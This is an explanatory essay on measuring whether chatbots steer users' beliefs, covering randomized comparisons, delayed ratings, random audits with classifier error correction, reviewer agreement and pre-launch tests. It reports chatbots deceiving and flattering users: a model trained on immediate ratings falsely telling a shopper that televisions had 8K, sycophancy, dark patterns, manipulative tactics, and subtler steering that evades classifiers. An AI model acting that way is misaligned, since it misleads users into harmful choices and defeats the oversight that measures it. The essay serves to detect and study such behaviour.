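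Even when both groups knew the hidden aim, the unwarned participants rated the advice 0.8 points more helpful than the warned participants. Telling users about a fault weeks later may therefore undo less of its effect than a warning during the conversation would have prevented. However, the warned group had also seen individual tactics pointed out, so timing may not be the only reason for the gap.

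A company can compare two versions of a chatbot by randomly assigning users to them and asking one question afterwards. It doesn't need a "before" rating from every user, because random assignment gives the groups similar beliefs on average at the start. Skipping that rating also avoids making users watch for a change in their own opinion. But individual ratings vary a lot. In the DISARM experiment, the shifts had a standard deviation of about 24 points. With that much variation, the company would need about 63 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference, and about 1,000 to detect a 3-point difference. It would learn whether one version moves people further than the other on average, but not whether a version changed the opinion of a particular user, such as Mara.

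The company also has to choose its questions in advance. "How well does your partner treat you?" would suit Mara's conversation, but a chatbot can change beliefs that nobody thought to ask about.

### Choices and records

Researchers can also look at what people do. AI Watchdog's warnings, for instance, changed which suggestions people followed without changing how often they flagged a problem. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after the trial, they said whether they would talk to an AI or a person about personal issues. According to the paper, emotional support from AI shifted these preferences even when people had not chosen it, a change few users would think to complain about.

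Official records can reveal an influence that people have forgotten. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) followed patients who used a chatbot around a medical visit and then lost access to it. Three to six months later, they were visiting doctors as often as the control group, but the chatbot's effect on medical testing was still visible. The researchers suggest that patients may have kept consulting other AI tools, or that a single exposure may have changed what they asked doctors for.

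Researchers can also take the chatbot away. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared 233 people from a group that had given up AI for a time with 209 from a control group. Two weeks after the break ended, the first group was still less lonely. The groups also differed in how competent and autonomous they felt, though these differences had not been significant when the break ended. People who use a chatbot every day would struggle to report such effects, because they don't know how they would feel without it.

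None of these methods can separate steering from other kinds of influence. A change in medical testing may be good for patients, and someone who becomes less lonely without AI may still have valued its advice.

### Ratings after the consequences are known

A user who rates a chatbot's shopping advice immediately is partly rating a prediction of how the product will turn out. The chatbot can improve that rating by helping her choose well or by making her too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting the rating after the user learns how the product turned out.

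Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none on sale has it. She gives a rating of 5 if she gets what she wanted, 1 if she is disappointed and 3 if she buys nothing. If a chatbot convinces her that one model has a 90% chance of being 8K, she rates the conversation by how satisfied she expects to be, at about 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. An honest chatbot gets a 3 because she buys nothing. Once the television arrives, her rating of the misleading chatbot falls to 1, below the honest chatbot's 3.

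Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models on the reactions of simulated customers seeking help with shopping, restaurants and courses. When the customers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training but their actual benefit fell. One trained model falsely said that two televisions met a customer's need for 8K. When customers rated the advice after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, their actual benefit rose.

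The researchers then tested two of the models on shopping tasks with 200 paid participants. The ratings below are on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product:

| Ratings used to train the chatbot | Participants' rating straight after choosing | Their rating after learning the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
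| After the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots by immediate ratings would have seen no meaningful difference, because with about 100 people per group, a gap of 0.05 points could easily be chance. The later ratings differ by more than a point.

Real outcomes can take months to appear, and it would be unethical to give people harmful advice to see what happens. Liang and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the outcomes during training. They argue that even inaccurate simulations give the chatbot no incentive to mislead, provided that its words cannot influence the simulated outcomes. Errors in the simulation can still bias the chatbot's advice. If the simulation always predicted that people are happier after leaving a partner, training would favour advice to leave.

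Researchers can also ask about people's lives instead of their satisfaction with the advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a British trial in which people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, careers or relationships. Two weeks later, 75% said they had followed its advice, and the share was still 60% for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. Yet the advice did not improve their well-being. This suggests that willingness to follow advice is a poor measure of its value, though it does not by itself show that the chatbot steered anyone.

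### What waiting cannot correct

Later ratings helped in Liang and colleagues' experiment because participants learned a plain fact about the product. Mara may never learn anything comparable about Tom. If she still believes in the spring that he neglected her, she will judge the advice by that belief. She could rate it higher than she did on the night, particularly if Tom reacted angrily to her leaving and she took it as confirmation. Waiting exposes steering when later events contradict what the user came to believe and she regrets acting on it, but not when she still holds the belief and nothing has challenged it.

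People's feelings also change over time for reasons unrelated to the advice. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), participants who had one session with a chatbot scored 9.8 points lower on a scale of breakup distress a month later. But the control group's score fell by 7.3 points, so about three-quarters of the improvement would probably have happened without the chatbot. Mara might feel better in the spring because months have passed, and give the chatbot the credit.

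Users' enthusiasm can also fade. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) found that people who had used a chatbot initially gave it a recommendation score 0.86 standard deviations higher than a control group gave its own alternative. Within two weeks, the gap had shrunk to 0.32. A company therefore needs a control group for later ratings as well, or it may mistake such changes for effects of the advice.

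Many users will also have dropped out by then. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439, or 37.1%, completed the second survey. The researchers used a statistical model to correct for this, but as with missing thumbs ratings, the correction depends on assumptions. Suppose 20% of the people who returned had regretted a chatbot's advice. With no assumptions about the rest, the share among all the original users could be from 7% to 70%.

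### Random audits

A company can avoid both self-selection and dropout by examining a random sample of conversations. To protect privacy, it can have a language model classify them and show employees only totals and summaries, much as Sharma and colleagues did with Claude conversations.

If the classifier flags 10 of 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, the flagged share is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Because the sample is random, the interval applies to all conversations, including those nobody rated. But it accounts only for sampling error, so it would be an interval for the rate of steering only if the classifier made no mistakes.

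Suppose instead that the true share is 0.1%, and that the classifier catches 90% of steering but wrongly flags 1% of other conversations:

| | Steering | No steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |

The company would estimate that 1.1% of conversations involve steering, eleven times the true share, and more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

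Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, originally for medical tests and similar screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that act as classifiers:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But the company has to know the false-positive rate almost exactly. If it uses 1% when the real rate is 1.1%, it will get an estimate of 0.21%, about twice the true share. If the real rate is 0.9%, the estimate will fall below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to study reviews of scientific papers, sets negative estimates to zero. A company that did the same would report no steering.

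The company can estimate the classifier's error rates by having people label some of the same conversations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. Because a language model can classify a huge number of conversations cheaply, the number of human labels soon limits precision. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval ten percentage points wide, which is far too wide for a problem that affects 0.1% of conversations.

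If the company labels 1,000 conversations that involve no steering and measures a false-positive rate of 1%, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, six times the share of steered conversations it wants to estimate. Reducing the margin to 0.05 points would take about 150,000 labelled conversations without steering. Nearly all the labels should go to such conversations because, when the true share is 0.1%, the formula used by Lee and colleagues gives uncertainty about the false-positive rate about a million times as much weight as uncertainty about the detection rate.

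Having people read only the 109 flagged conversations and pick out the nine real cases would take less work. The company would need permission to read them, and it would still miss the one case the classifier overlooked. But it would no longer need a precise false-positive rate, and engineers would have examples to learn from.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same error rates for two models can bias a comparison between them if the classifier performs differently on each. Suppose that two versions of a chatbot each steer 1% of users, but the new one does so more subtly, so the classifier catches 45% of its cases instead of 90%. If the company used error rates measured on the old version, the correction would put the new version's share at 0.49%, and the company would wrongly conclude that it had roughly halved steering.

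### When people disagree about what they see

These corrections assume that human reviewers can give the right answer. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* gives reason to doubt this. The researchers had hoped to build a classifier to identify manipulative tactics and hidden aims from the text alone. When two of them independently labelled 100 chatbot replies, their agreement (measured by kappa) was only 0.35 to 0.49. A language model's agreement with them was 0.01 to 0.11.

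Kappa is zero when two people agree only as often as chance would predict, and one when they always agree. If two reviewers each flag 10% of replies at random, they will agree on 82%, mostly because both leave the same replies unflagged. If they flag at the same rate but agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Percentage agreement can therefore be high even when reviewers disagree a lot about rare problems. The language model in the DISARM study did barely better than chance.

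The researchers abandoned the classifier. For the experiment, they had the chatbot choose a tactic and write it down before each reply, and DISARM took its labels from these written plans. A company cannot do that with a chatbot that steers people unintentionally, because there is no plan to read.

The task may have been harder than necessary because the researchers worked with 17 tactics. Poonsiriwong and colleagues looked for only five dark patterns, and their human coders largely agreed with the script about where the patterns appeared. A company could ask an even simpler question, such as whether the chatbot took account of every important fact the user mentioned. In Mara's case, reviewers could answer no without having to agree on whether the chatbot had manipulated her.

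Users' messages are a weak indicator of steering. DISARM classified 1,927 messages from participants who had received warnings. Participants questioned the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of these messages and showed no resistance in 40.5%. Those who more often went along with the chatbot shifted further towards its aim, but the correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation, so an auditor could not reliably identify steered users by how agreeable they seemed.

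### Tests before launch

Companies can also test a chatbot before anybody relies on it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite the DarkBench benchmark, which found dark patterns in roughly half of its test conversations across 14 models. They also cite a study that simulated more than 157,000 conversation turns based on documented cases of harm and found safety failures related to depression, addiction and suicide. Such tests show what a chatbot does in difficult situations, but not how often those situations arise or how real people respond.

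With a simulated user, the tester knows the whole story and can change one part of it. A tester could run Mara's conversation once with the operation and once without it. If the chatbot describes Tom the same way both times, it is ignoring evidence in his favour. The tester could also have Tom tell the story and check whether the chatbot sides with whoever is talking. These tests don't require anyone to guess the chatbot's motives, and the company can repeat them for every new version.

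But simulated users have only the weaknesses that testers think to give them, so a chatbot that targets a small minority of users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, could still pass the test. Paid participants react like real people, but they usually have less at stake than Mara did.

Researchers may also test for steering that is too obvious. The first version of the DISARM chatbot was often so pushy that people in a 12-person pilot recognised what it was doing, and the researchers had to make it subtler. A test based on the first version would have overstated how well people notice manipulation. Results also become less informative if the company trains the chatbot on the test, as may have happened with OpenAI's sycophancy score for GPT-5.

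### Reports from relatives and clinicians

Relatives and doctors can notice a change that the user does not see as a problem. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a clinical case report of new psychosis associated with AI use, and a lawsuit that Google and an AI company settled with a Florida mother over her teenage son's suicide. A doctor may also know the patient's medical history and whether the symptoms began before the chatbot conversations, which a company could not learn from a transcript.

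These reports are most useful for severe harm. A doctor is unlikely to investigate a chatbot because a patient has left her partner, and Mara might not mention it. Relatives also have their own interests. If Tom learned about the conversation, he could sincerely report that a chatbot had turned Mara against him, whether or not its advice had been balanced. The company should not let him read her conversation to find out, but it could use his account to design a test for one-sided advice about partners.

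### Keeping ratings out of training

A company that uses these measurements could still collect thumbs ratings for monitoring but not for training. Once a chatbot has been trained to earn thumbs-up, a higher positivity rate could mean that it has become more useful or merely better at pleasing people. If the company keeps ratings out of training, a sudden drop is still a useful warning of visible faults, such as broken code or a rude tone. Mara's thumbs-up would still raise the positivity rate on the dashboard, but it would not train the next model to answer as hers did.

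How much is lost by giving up the ratings depends on what replaces them. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the chatbot trained on later ratings did almost as well on immediate satisfaction as the one trained to maximise it. But that chatbot still learned from feedback, and a product's features are easy to check. For a chatbot's tone or sense of humour, the user's reaction may be the best evidence available, and paid annotators are only a partial substitute.

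Ratings can also influence a chatbot that isn't trained on them. Suppose a company trains ten versions without ratings, tests each on users and launches the one with the most thumbs-up. If the versions' ratings vary by chance around an average, the winner's rating will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above that average. All users then get whatever made that version popular, which may include flattery.

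To limit this, the company could use ratings as a minimum standard. It would reject a version whose ratings fell sharply, but would not favor a version for having 81% positive ratings instead of 80%. It would choose among the remaining versions using other measures, such as audits and tests of beliefs. But it would sometimes pass over a version that users liked better for good reasons.
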